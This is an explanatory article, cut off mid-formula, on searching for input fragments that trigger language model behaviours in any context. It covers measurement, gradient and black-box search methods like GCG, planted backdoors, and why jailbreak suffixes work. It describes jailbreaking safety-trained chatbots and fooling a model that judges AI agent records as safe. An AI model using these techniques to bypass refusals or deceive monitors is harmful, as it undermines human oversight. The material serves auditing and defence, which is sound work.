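# Searching for input fragments that trigger a language model behavior in any context

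## What a context-independent trigger is and how it is measured

A trigger is a piece of input that makes a language model much more likely to behave in a particular way, such as refusing a request or writing insecure code. A context-independent trigger is a rarer kind, a short fragment that has its effect whatever text surrounds it. Attackers want such fragments because they can reuse one string in any prompt, and the people who audit and defend models want to find them first. Researchers can't test every possible context, so they measure how often the fragment produces the behavior when placed in a sample of contexts, and the result depends a good deal on which sample they use.

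A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. This choice is usually partly random, so the same input can produce different replies on different runs.

A fragment's context is everything else in the prompt, which is the model's whole input. In a finished product, the prompt usually begins with a system prompt, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as application-specific instructions from the model developer or application designer. The earlier conversation, any attached documents and the current request come next. When the model works as an agent, running commands or browsing on a user's behalf, the prompt also includes the output of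 the tools it uses.

### Deciding whether the behavior happened

A judge decides whether each reply shows the behavior. It can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice affects which replies are counted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on tampered models, describes a language model that the program's testers had trained to answer a question correctly and then, if a certain word appeared in the prompt, drift into an advertisement for a fictional product. The model also produced advertisements that were not in its training examples. A rule that searched replies only for the advertisements in those examples would have missed the new ones.

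Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, considered an earlier string-matching rule too brittle and instead used a classifier to label each reply harmful or harmless. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used a classifier that grades harmful replies from 0 to 1. They counted scores of 0.65 and above as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and those in between as borderline. Changing these thresholds can change the success rates.

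Judges also make mistakes, which affect the measured rates. If a judge misses a share *m* of the replies that show the behavior and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't, the measured rate is *f* + *r*(1 − *m* − *f*), where *r* is the true rate. Subtracting the rate without the fragment from the rate with it cancels the lone *f*, so the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*). With both error rates at 0.1, a true difference of 0.80 is measured as 0.64. Judge errors therefore shrink an effect but don't create one, provided the error rates are the same with and without the fragment. If the fragment also changes the length or format of replies, the error rates may differ, and part of the measured difference then comes from the judge.

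### Reliability, lift and the worst case

Start with a single prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a reply to one fixed query shows the behavior. One way to estimate it is to sample many replies and count. The measures of a trigger average this quantity over contexts. Write *t* for the fragment and *c* for a context:

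Reliability = the average over contexts *c* of P(behavior | *c* with *t*)

Lift = reliability − the average over the same contexts of P(behavior | *c* without *t*)

Worst-case reliability = the minimum, over kinds of context, of the reliability within that kind

Suppose an auditor suspects that some fragment makes a model advertise. The auditor collects 200 contexts and samples two replies to each, one with the fragment and one without it. Advertisements appear in 180 of the replies with the fragment and 20 of the replies without it. Reliability is 180/200, or 0.90, and the rate without the fragment is 20/200, or 0.10. Lift is the difference between the two, 0.80.

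Of the 200 contexts, 150 were chats and 50 were coding tasks. The 180 advertisements appeared in 147 of the chats (98%) and 33 of the coding tasks (66%), so the fragment's worst-case reliability is 0.66, compared with an average of 0.90. Someone who runs a coding assistant and read only the average would expect the fragment to fail one time in ten, but it fails about one time in three on coding tasks.

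The same totals, and so the same overall lift, can also come from very different lifts within coding tasks. If all 20 of the advertisements without the fragment came up in coding tasks, the model was already advertising in 40% of them, and the fragment's lift there is only 0.26. If all 20 came up in chats, the lift in coding tasks is 0.66.

The worst-case success rate also needs care because it is estimated from the smallest groups. With 33 successes in 50, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.78. The more kinds of context an auditor divides the sample into, the lower the minimum will fall by chance alone, so it makes sense to choose the kinds beforehand and include enough contexts of each.

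Sampling several replies from each context can distinguish a fragment that always triggers the behavior in 90% of contexts and never in the rest from one that triggers it 90% of the time in every context. One reply per context is not enough, because both fragments would trigger the behavior in about 90% of replies.

Meade and colleagues report lift, the success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it. Their baselines show why reliability alone is not enough. With no trigger, Koala-7B, a small open model, gave harmful replies to 32% of the instructions in one benchmark, while Llama2-7B-Chat gave none. A fragment that scored 32% on that benchmark would therefore have a lift of zero on Koala-7B and 32 percentage points on Llama2-7B-Chat. They also set negative differences to zero, which matters little to an attacker. An auditor should probably keep the negative values, because a fragment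 that suppresses a behavior is also a finding, and because zeroing them makes the average lift of a batch of useless fragments slightly positive.

All of these measurements can be made with black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading replies. NIST defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Papers on language models tend to use the term more loosely, for having the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and being able to compute from them how a small change to the input would change the output. NIST would call that gray-box access if the training data stayed secret. The type of access matters when searching for a fragment rather than just testing one. For example, a trigger scanner from Microsoft needs the model files, so it cannot work on a model that outsiders can reach only through a query interface.

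### Which contexts "any context" means

A trigger's average success rate depends on the set of contexts tested, and "any context" means any context in that set. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) defines its triggers as working on any input from a given dataset. Ben-Tov and colleagues score a suffix, a string that an attacker appends to a request, by its success rate over a fixed set of 741 harmful instructions, and call this its universality score. On the main model they studied, most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the instructions and the strongest on 20 to 60%. "Universal" is therefore a matter of degree in this literature, and sometimes the degree is small. Because all 741 contexts are harmful requests, a score of 0.6 doesn't measure what the same suffix would do at the end of a long spreadsheet.

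The hypothetical auditor measured 0.90 on a mix of three chats to every coding task. The same fragment in the same model would score 0.82 on an even mix, and 0.69 on a product where nine in ten requests are coding tasks.

In a more extreme case, the testers in the intelligence program built what Reese and colleagues call class-conditional triggers for image classifiers. Each is a colored patch that makes the classifier mislabel images of one class and has no effect on images of any other. A flawless trigger of this kind scores only about 0.10 when averaged over ten equally common classes, so a search that ranks candidates by their average would discard it. The testers also built triggers that worked only in one part of the image. The equivalent for text is the fragment's position (at the start, at the end or inside the system prompt), so a reliability figure is incomplete without it.

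For an auditor, the natural choice is the traffic the model will receive in deployment, but this is hard to get in advance. Jones and colleagues assume for their forecasts that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that this may not hold. Data from a trial release reduces the mismatch but can't show how use will change over time. Test sets also hold only hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

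Worst-case reliability is a fragment's lowest reliability across settings, whereas Jones and colleagues' worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among some number of queries. The claim that a trigger works in any context depends on the minimum, but a trigger can be dangerous even when that minimum is low. For example, a fragment that fails nearly everywhere but works every time inside one company's payment tool has very low worst-case reliability, and that company should still worry about it.

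### Universality and transfer

A fragment is universal if it triggers the behavior across many contexts in one model, and it transfers if it works in a model other than the one it was found on. To test universality, researchers vary the contexts and keep the model fixed. To test transfer, they use the same contexts with different models.

The literature blurs the distinction between universality, which means working across inputs, and transfer, which means working across models. Meade and colleagues say in their title that universal triggers are not universal, but they are disputing transfer, which they found inconsistent among 13 open models. In the same study, most triggers that they optimized on models with a lighter form of safety training also worked on new harmful instructions from five benchmarks. A fragment can therefore be fairly universal and still transfer badly. A fragment might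 also work in a dozen models but only on a single request.

### Where triggers come from

Some triggers exist because somebody put them there. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a conditional policy. For an input *x*, an output *y* and a trigger *T*:

P(*y* | *x*) = P_target(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and P_baseline(*y* | *x*) otherwise

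The condition depends only on whether *T* is in the input, not on the rest of *x*, so this definition has context independence built in. This is an idealization, since reliability still depends on how often the target policy produces the behavior, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered versions of a trigger often work as well. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, showed that an ordinary string anywhere in an agent's context can activate a hidden command once someone has tampered with a model's weights.

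Anyone who plants a trigger has to choose how common its wording should be. Reese and colleagues found that random words seldom set off the behavior by accident but are easy to notice, while everyday phrases are hard to notice but also appear in innocent use. Auditors want to find planted triggers because many organizations run models they did not train. A buyer who finds one has evidence of tampering and can reject the model. Training in-house protects a developer only partly, since no developer can check every document in a training set drawn from the web.

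Other triggers turn up in models that nobody tampered with. A search procedure tries fragments until one causes the behavior. Such a fragment is a kind of adversarial example, a modified input that causes a model to misbehave, and in testing it looks much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues point out that a patch on an image that produces a strong and consistent error could be either. To help distinguish the two, the program's testers trained their models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout. Auditors want to find these fragments to learn what an outsider with no role in training could make the model do. The remedy also differs from that for a backdoor, since the developer filters the input or strengthens the model and nobody has grounds to accuse the supplier.

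The remaining triggers are natural cues, associations that a model picked up from ordinary training data without anyone intending it. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to associate cows with grass. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a likely case in a language model. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave 50 coding tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and varied an irrelevant detail in the system prompt, whom the code was for. Without this detail, the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned one place that the Chinese Communist Party likely considers sensitive, it did so 27.2% of the time. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline; the absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

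That is a weak trigger by the standards of this field, and the estimate is noisy. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details with 250 replies each, so each rate has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, and the most striking of the 121 results will tend to be too high by chance. Still, the company reports statistically significant effects for several of the sensitive terms. It doesn't know the cause, but it conjectures that training the model to follow Chinese content rules accidentally gave certain words negative associations. It thinks deliberate training toward insecure code is unlikely.

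Cues like this concern auditors because a developer whose organization is in a place that triggers the behavior would type the words in good faith, with no attacker involved. Natural cues are also harder to fix than planted triggers, which developers can sometimes train out of a model. Reese and colleagues note that fixing a natural cue requires work on the training data or on how the developer aligns the model.

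## How fragments are searched for

Even short fragments are too numerous to test exhaustively. A model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 30,000³, or 2.7 × 10¹³, possible three-token fragments. Testing a thousand per second, each in a single context, would take about 850 years. For fragments of twenty tokens, a common length in recent work, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possibilities. Every practical method therefore tests only a tiny share of them, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose which to test.

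### Minimizing an average loss

The searcher chooses a target output *y*, a fragment length *k* and a batch of *n* contexts, then looks for the fragment *t* with the lowest average loss:

minimize over *t* in *V*ᵏ: (1/*n*) × Σ Loss(*y*; *c* with *t*), summed over the contexts *c*

*V* is the vocabulary, so *V*ᵏ is the set of all strings of *k* tokens. The loss gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to produce the target. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the target's probability, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

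Averaging the loss over contexts pushes the search toward fragments that work in any context. Suppose the batch has ten contexts. One fragment gives the target a probability of 0.99 in the first context and 0.01 in the other nine, for an average loss of 4.15. Another gives it a probability of 0.5 in all ten, for an average loss of 0.69. A search on the first context alone would keep the first fragment, but a search on the average loss would keep the second.

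Fragments with the same average loss can differ in reliability, though. Suppose a third fragment gives the target a probability of 0.999 in nine contexts and 0.001 in the tenth. Its average loss is also 0.69, but its reliability is 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the fragment that works half the time in every context. In the tenth context, it almost never works. The search would not distinguish between these two fragments, although the difference would matter to an auditor.

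Some fragments are fairly universal even when the search doesn't select for universality. Wallace and colleagues searched for fragments that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write racist text whatever the user had typed. They got similar results when they left the user's text out of the search.

The target for a classifier is a label, but for a model that writes free text, the searcher has to choose words to represent the behavior. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for fragments that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. They used the opening words of a compliant reply as the target, reasoning that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. Targeting a complete answer would have tied the fragment to one request. If the target were only the first word, a fragment could produce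 it by changing the subject, without making the model comply.

A search can succeed on any such stand-in and still mostly fail to produce the behavior itself. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) used a different target, the internal state that a model has under a steering vector. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior, in this case to make it refuse less. Akar searched for a separate suffix for each of 22 harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. With the suffixes, 90.9% of the replies avoided a list of standard refusal phrases, but a stricter classifier classified only 27.3% as real compliance.

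### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

Wallace and colleagues begin with a fragment made of one common word repeated, and improve it by swapping tokens. To choose the swaps they use the model's gradients, so they need white-box access. Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each of those numbers rises. For a candidate with embedding *e*′ at position *i*, the estimate is:

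estimated change in loss = (*e*′ − *e*ᵢ) · *g*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of the token now at position *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the gradient there, averaged over the batch of contexts. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the old token to the new one. Wallace and colleagues adapted it from HotFlip, an earlier method for attacking one input at a time. Scoring the entire vocabulary this way took less computation than running any of their models once.

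In a toy version of the search, each embedding has two numbers, the batch has two contexts, and there are four candidate tokens. The current token's embedding is (1, 0), and the average loss is 2.30. The gradient is (0.6, −0.9) in the first context and (0.2, 0.7) in the second, so the average gradient is (0.4, −0.1).

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change, context 1 | Estimated change, context 2 | Average estimate | Actual loss after the swap |
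|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 1) | −1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | not tested |
| paper | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.55 | 1.60 |
| seldom | (−1, 0) | −1.20 | −0.40 | −0.80 | 2.10 |
| green | (2, 0.5) | +0.15 | +0.55 | +0.35 | not tested |

For "paper", the move from the current token is (−1.5, −0.5), so the estimate is 0.4 × (−1.5) + (−0.1) × (−0.5) = −0.55. A search on the first context alone would choose "river", which is estimated to increase the loss in the second. The average ranks "seldom" first and "paper" second, so the searcher runs the model with each and measures the real loss, which is lower for "paper". The estimate for "seldom" was much too optimistic because that token is further from the current one, and a straight-line estimate gets less accurate with distance.

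This is why the methods use gradients only to shortlist candidates, then check them by running the model. Wallace and colleagues check them with a beam search. They work through the fragment from left to right, try the best candidates at each position (20, for example) and keep the few partial fragments with the lowest actual loss (perhaps 5). Then they repeat this on new batches. When they restarted the search from several random fragments, the final losses were all similar, which they took to mean that many effective triggers exist.

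### What the early triggers showed about datasets

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues tested models that were small and specialized by today's standards. One task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single word to the front of the second sentence reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, from 89.94% to 0.55%. One negative word led a model to label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

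Wallace and colleagues traced the triggers' effect to word-label associations in the dataset. For each word *w* and label *l*, they computed the pointwise mutual information, log[P(*w*, *l*) / (P(*w*)P(*l*))], which is high when the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. The trigger words scored very high for the labels they triggered. Three of the highest-scoring words for "contradiction", taken straight from the dataset without a search, cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%. Anyone with the training data could have found this weakness by counting words, so the search is more useful to an auditor who has only the model.

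Triggers were much less effective on contradiction pairs, lowering accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predicted entailment when the two sentences shared many words. A fixed fragment can't increase the overlap between two sentences that the searcher has never seen. If that is right, some behaviors can't be triggered reliably by any context-independent fragment, because they depend on how parts of the context relate to each other.

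The researchers also found a fragment that made a model give the attacker's chosen answer to 72% of the "why" questions in SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. Models for this task answer by selecting a phrase from a paragraph, and the fragment added the attacker's phrase to that paragraph. On the model used for the search, the fragment succeeded on 31.6% of the 155 questions. The 72% comes from a second model, after the researchers had tried removing various tokens and kept the version that worked best on that model, so it probably overstates the fragment's success a little.

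Word counts explained much less here, since fragments built from high-scoring words did barely better than inserting the attacker's answer alone. Cutting every question down to its question word, such as "who" or "when", raised the success rate to between 96% and 100%. The models were largely choosing whatever phrase looked like the right type of answer.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Larger, safety-trained chatbots were harder to attack, and several automatic searches failed on them. Zou and colleagues had much more success with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG slightly modifies AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position in the fragment at each step and tests replacements only there. GCG instead shortlists replacements for every position, randomly samples swaps from the combined shortlists, runs the model on each one and makes the best swap.

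In the GCG experiments, the fragment had 20 tokens and each position had a shortlist of 256 candidate tokens. A vocabulary of 30,000 would allow 600,000 single-token swaps at each step. Using the gradient to choose the shortlists reduces these to 20 × 256 = 5,120, and GCG tests a random 512 of them. AutoPrompt also ran 512 tests per step, so GCG's greater success came from spreading the same number of tests over all the positions.

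To find a universal fragment, GCG sums the losses and gradients from many requests, after rescaling the gradients so that no single request dominates. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current fragment works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than using every request from the start.

They searched on 25 harmful requests and tested on 100 held-out ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the GCG fragment succeeded on 84% of the held-out requests and the AutoPrompt fragment on 35%. Meade and colleagues found a 0% success rate for this model without a fragment on another benchmark, which suggests that the fragments caused nearly all of these successes. On Vicuna-7B, an easier target, both methods reached 98%.

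An auditor using only AutoPrompt would have concluded that about a third of such requests were exposed on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The number a search produces is a lower bound on what some fragment could do, and the bound can be very loose. A failed search is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if nobody has shown that the same search works on a comparable model with a known weakness.

The contexts in that study were all short harmful requests with the fragment at the end. Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, tried a much wider range. They adapted GCG to search for triggers that would make a model output any text the attacker chose, and they trained on 5,000 examples covering many kinds of instruction, with the trigger inserted at a random point. Only an exact copy of the chosen text counted as a success.

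On 800 test examples, the triggers succeeded 67.8% of the time on Qwen-2-7B and 54.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. A simple handwritten instruction to the same effect succeeded about 12% of the time on each model. The trigger's position in the user's text had little effect on success. Keeping a system prompt secret therefore offers defenders little protection against a trigger trained to work under many different prompts.

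### Smoothing the problem out

Gradients are awkward to use on text because tokens are discrete. A continuous relaxation lets the search move through points between tokens and then convert the result back into tokens.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced a version called GBDA. It adjusts a table of probabilities for every token at every position, rather than a single fragment, to minimize the expected loss of a fragment drawn from the table. Gradients can't pass through the draw of a discrete token, so GBDA uses a standard technique called the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities and turns them into a weighted blend of tokens. At the end, the searcher takes the most probable token at each position.

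Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, proposed PEZ, which keeps a set of freely moving vectors *P*, one for each position. Each step rounds them to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there and applies it to the unrounded vectors:

*P*′ = the real token embeddings nearest to *P*

*P* ← *P* − γ × (gradient of the loss at *P*′)

The number γ sets the step size. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which used PEZ to recover a prompt from a picture, describes PEZ as fast and lightweight. Keeping the unrounded vectors lets small steps add up. For example, if a search starts at a token at 0 on a line and moves toward another token at 1 in steps of 0.2, rounding after every step would return it to 0 each time. PEZ moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token becomes the one at 1.

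GBDA and PEZ did badly in Zou and colleagues' comparison. On held-out requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, GBDA succeeded 0% of the time and PEZ 1%. Even on Vicuna-7B, they reached only 6% and 3%.

An experiment in Akar's thesis may help explain PEZ's failures. Akar searched for a suffix that made Gemma-2-2B answer in German, again by imitating a steering vector. A suffix of free vectors produced German answers to 29 of 30 prompts, compared with 16 of 30 for a suffix of real tokens optimized for the same steering strength. When Akar replaced each free vector with the nearest real token, none of the answers were in German. Evidently, a vector can work well even when no token near it does. PEZ measures its gradients at real tokens partly to avoid this problem, so the experiment can only be a partial explanation.

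### Searching for the output as well

All of these methods need a target. An auditor may know the kind of behavior to look for, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic continuation, without knowing what words the model would use. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore search for the prompt *x* and the output *o* together:

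maximize over *x* and *o*: φ(*x*, *o*) + λ log P(*o* | *x*)

The score φ measures how well the pair fits the description. The second term rewards outputs that the model would produce after that prompt, and λ sets the weight of this term.

The algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time in either the prompt or the output. The gradient formula from earlier is not enough for output tokens, because their gradients reflect how a token affects the words after it but not how likely the model was to write that token. For the last token, the log-probability term has no gradient. ARCA computes the missing part exactly by running the model once, and approximates only the rest. It also averages the approximation over several random tokens instead of using only the current one.

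In one test, the researchers used each method to search for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce specific three-token toxic outputs. Among outputs for which at least one method ever found a prompt, ARCA's average success rate was 58%, against 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. When the researchers searched for any non-toxic prompt with a toxic continuation, without specifying the output, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none.

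The score φ must be chosen carefully, because when it was a neural toxicity classifier, the search returned text that fooled the classifier without showing the behavior. The researchers switched to a simpler score based on individual words. Each result is also a complete prompt that has been shown to work only once. An auditor would still have to insert it into other contexts and measure its lift before claiming that it triggers the behavior in any context.

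### Searching without gradients

A searcher with only black-box access can't compute gradients but can still try fragments, see how the model's answers change, and keep the fragments that work better. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) ran this kind of search against Jev, a commercial typed decision model. This type of model takes a fixed question and a document and returns a probability for each possible answer rather than text, which makes it fast, cheap and convenient to search against.

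The researchers used an evolutionary search that kept the 16 best suffixes found so far and produced 64 variations at a time by inserting, deleting, replacing or rearranging words from a list of about 110. For each of nine datasets, the search could test up to 5,000 candidates, scoring each by the average probability of a wrong "no" over 10 training documents. A full search would therefore take up to 50,000 queries and cost around $2.50, based on the price the researchers report for email-length texts, about 10 cents for 2,000 queries.

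The suffixes could not contain words related to the question, such as "team" or "league" when the question was whether a news story was about sports. This restriction kept the right answer the same, so a changed answer was an error. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the search queried a promising suffix three more times and accepted it only if at least two of those queries also gave the wrong answer.

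The resulting suffixes flipped 114 of 264 held-out documents (43%). No documents flipped when left unchanged or when given a neutral note of the kind that might end any document, so the effect didn't come simply from adding text.

The 43% is an average over nine suffixes, one for each dataset. The individual rates range from 10% to 67%, and this range is a better guide to what to expect on a new dataset than the 95% confidence interval of 37% to 49%. All the tests used documents to which Jev had confidently and correctly answered "yes", so they didn't measure flips from "no" to "yes".

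Some suffixes also worked on datasets other than the one they were found on. One suffix found on computer science papers flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, each with a different question. This was unusual, as the average flip rate over all 72 pairs of datasets was 18%. Liu and colleagues call success on other datasets transfer between tasks, but it is a form of universality because only one model was involved.

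Before searching, the researchers tried standard prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document, such as a request to ignore the question and answer "no". None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on emails, so an audit that used only these injections would have found no failures. On three of the emails, random changes to a suffix, made without feedback from Jev's answers, never raised the probability of a wrong "no" above 0.07, so the feedback made the search work.

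Liu and colleagues argue that the suffixes succeeded where plain commands failed because they do not act as instructions. Most resemble a garbled question about whether a negative answer is accurate, and none specifies the answer Jev should give. In a retest, the unaltered suffixes flipped 46% of the documents. Swapping or deleting the negative word, deleting the word "question", or shuffling the word order reduced the rate to 4% or less. The exact wording therefore matters a great deal, but the shuffling result does not show that the suffixes aren't instructions, because shuffling the words would ruin an instruction too.

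Two other tests give stronger evidence that the suffixes don't work as instructions. In the first, the researchers added a warning to the trusted question, telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it. This should have weakened the suffixes if they worked as instructions, but the number of flipped documents rose from 122 to 155. On five datasets, almost every document flipped, apparently because the warning contained words that completed the pattern in the suffix. In the second test, Jev answered the same question in a different format, by choosing from named options. The suffixes never changed this answer on those five datasets, although an instruction to say "no" should have affected the answers in both formats.

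The case is strong for those five datasets. On the other four, the warning cut flips from 42 to 7, so those suffixes may work partly by being read as instructions. Meaning probably also matters in another of the study's experiments, where Jev judged whether records of AI agents' actions were safe. The search there produced a false note that a reviewer had found the record safe. The note flipped Jev's judgment on 9 of 30 held-out unsafe records on one benchmark, but a suffix found the same way flipped only 1 of 30 on another.

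### Making the fragments readable

Most of these searches produce gibberish or near-gibberish. A simple filter can catch such strings, and an auditor can learn little from them about what might go wrong in ordinary use. Readable fragments are more like the text in real documents, and people can at least form a hypothesis about why they work.

The usual way to find natural-sounding fragments is to add a fluency penalty to the loss. A language model computes how probable the fragment is as ordinary text, and the search balances this against the target behavior. The standard measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is low for natural text and high for nonsense. The GBDA paper uses such a penalty and reports more nonsensical token combinations without it. Jones and colleagues also added one to ARCA, and sometimes fixed the first few words of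 the prompt. The larger of the two models they audited yielded more natural prompts even without a penalty, perhaps because a better language model responds more predictably to ordinary text.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, combined a perplexity penalty with a grammatical filter that allowed only certain patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun. They tested three-word triggers on a classifier of movie reviews. The readable triggers cut its accuracy from 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones. Triggers from an unconstrained search cut it to 9% on both. The readability constraints seem to have weakened the attack by three points on negative reviews and not at all on positive ones.

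That is less impressive than it sounds, because the triggers were full of strongly positive or negative words. A classifier that reads a string of insults and then labels the review negative is partly working as intended. Wallace and colleagues had banned such words for this reason. Even picking words at random and keeping the best combination lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 11%, so the task was too easy to show much about how much requiring readable triggers weakens them.

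Akar had another language model rewrite the suffix halfway through the search. After 125 steps on a batch of prompts, GPT-5.5 turned the suffix into fluent text of the same length, and the search continued from there for another 125 steps. When the goal was to make Gemma-2-2B answer in German, this raised success on held-out prompts from 73.3% (22 of 30) to 96.7% (29 of 30). When the rewriting happened only at the end, success was 70% with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and zero with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

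For refusal, rewriting mostly made results worse. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, compliance with held-out harmful requests fell from 30% to 15% with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, and to 20% with Llama-3.1-8B. On requests from new categories, it fell from 30% to 5% and 15%, respectively. Each sample had only 20 requests, so the drop from 30% to 15% amounts to three requests. Still, across the models and splits that Akar tested, held-out compliance as scored by the stricter judge was never higher with rewriting than without.

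One explanation for the difference is that a short, fluent text can be a plain request for German, which a model will usually follow. The natural control is to ask for German in plain words, without any search. No equally simple request will stop a safety-trained model from refusing, so the search probably has to rely on odd combinations of tokens that a rewrite destroys. The final suffixes also may not be very readable, because the search kept swapping individual tokens after the rewrite and, as Akar notes, does nothing to keep the suffixes coherent.

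## Why some fragments work in almost every context

A search keeps the fragment that scores best, but the score doesn't show why one fragment works on only a single request and another works on hundreds. Researchers have looked for the reason inside models, mainly in attention, the operation that moves information between tokens.

A model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its representation, and updates it in a series of layers. Only attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and all earlier ones, then adds up transformed copies of their representations in proportion to their weights. The model computes the next token from the last token's representation alone. In a chat model, the last few tokens are template tokens, which the software adds after the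 user's message to mark the start of the reply. They are the same in every conversation, so any information they hold about the request must have come through attention. If nearly all of what they receive comes from a suffix, the suffix largely determines how the reply begins.

### Cutting and restoring the path from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied this in suffixes generated by GCG, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. They ran 300 searches, each on a single harmful instruction, and added suffixes from the searches' intermediate steps to reach 1,200. They then combined each suffix with 741 test instructions, for almost 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes still worked on more than a dozen of the test instructions, and the strongest on up to 60%. In a separate batch of searches, the average suffix's success rate varied by model, from 35% of the instructions in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 11% in Gemma-2-2B and 2%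 in Llama-3.1-8B.

In the first test, attention knockout, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked all attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens in every layer. Blocking the path to the template tokens made nearly every attack fail. Blocking other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail.

This result follows partly from the model's architecture. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, and the suffix comes after the instruction, so the instruction tokens carry no information about the suffix. If the path from the suffix to the template tokens is also cut, no information about the suffix reaches the last template token. The model then chooses its first word much as if the suffix weren't there, and that word usually begins a refusal.

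In some versions of the test, the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves. The knockout still defeated nearly all the attacks when they forced the first word to be "Sure", and more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes when they supplied a whole compliant opening phrase. The rest of the reply could still draw on the suffix directly in these tests, but that was usually not enough for the attack to succeed. The path to the template tokens therefore does more than produce a compliant first word.

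A knockout shows that a path is necessary, at least for the attacks tested, but not that it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why. If a behavior needs both component A and component B, breaking either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behavior back, but breaking only one has no effect because the other still produces it.

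Ben-Tov and colleagues tested sufficiency with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They assembled 300 pairs, each containing a failed attack and a successful one with the same instruction. They then reran the failed attack, but in every layer they replaced what attention delivered to the template tokens with the values from the successful attack. Most of the failed attacks now succeeded, even though their prompts still contained the original suffix. Extending the patch to the first few words of the reply raised the success rate slightly. Because the two prompts in a pair differed only in the suffix, the copied values must have carried its effect.

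The path is therefore necessary and, in most cases, sufficient. Neither test shows which heads or layers matter, since the researchers cut or replaced all of them together. By the criteria in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), an experiment like this supports the claim that changing these values changes refusal on the prompts tested, but it doesn't establish that this is the only mechanism or that it will explain a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request).

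### Measuring dominance

The third test measures how much of what reaches the last template token comes from the suffix. In a given layer, let **Y** be the total that attention adds to that token's representation, and let **Y**ₛ be the part that comes from a set of tokens *S*, such as the suffix. Each token's part is its own representation, transformed by the head and multiplied by its attention weight. The dominance score is:

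D(*S*) = (**Y**ₛ · **Y**) / (**Y** · **Y**)

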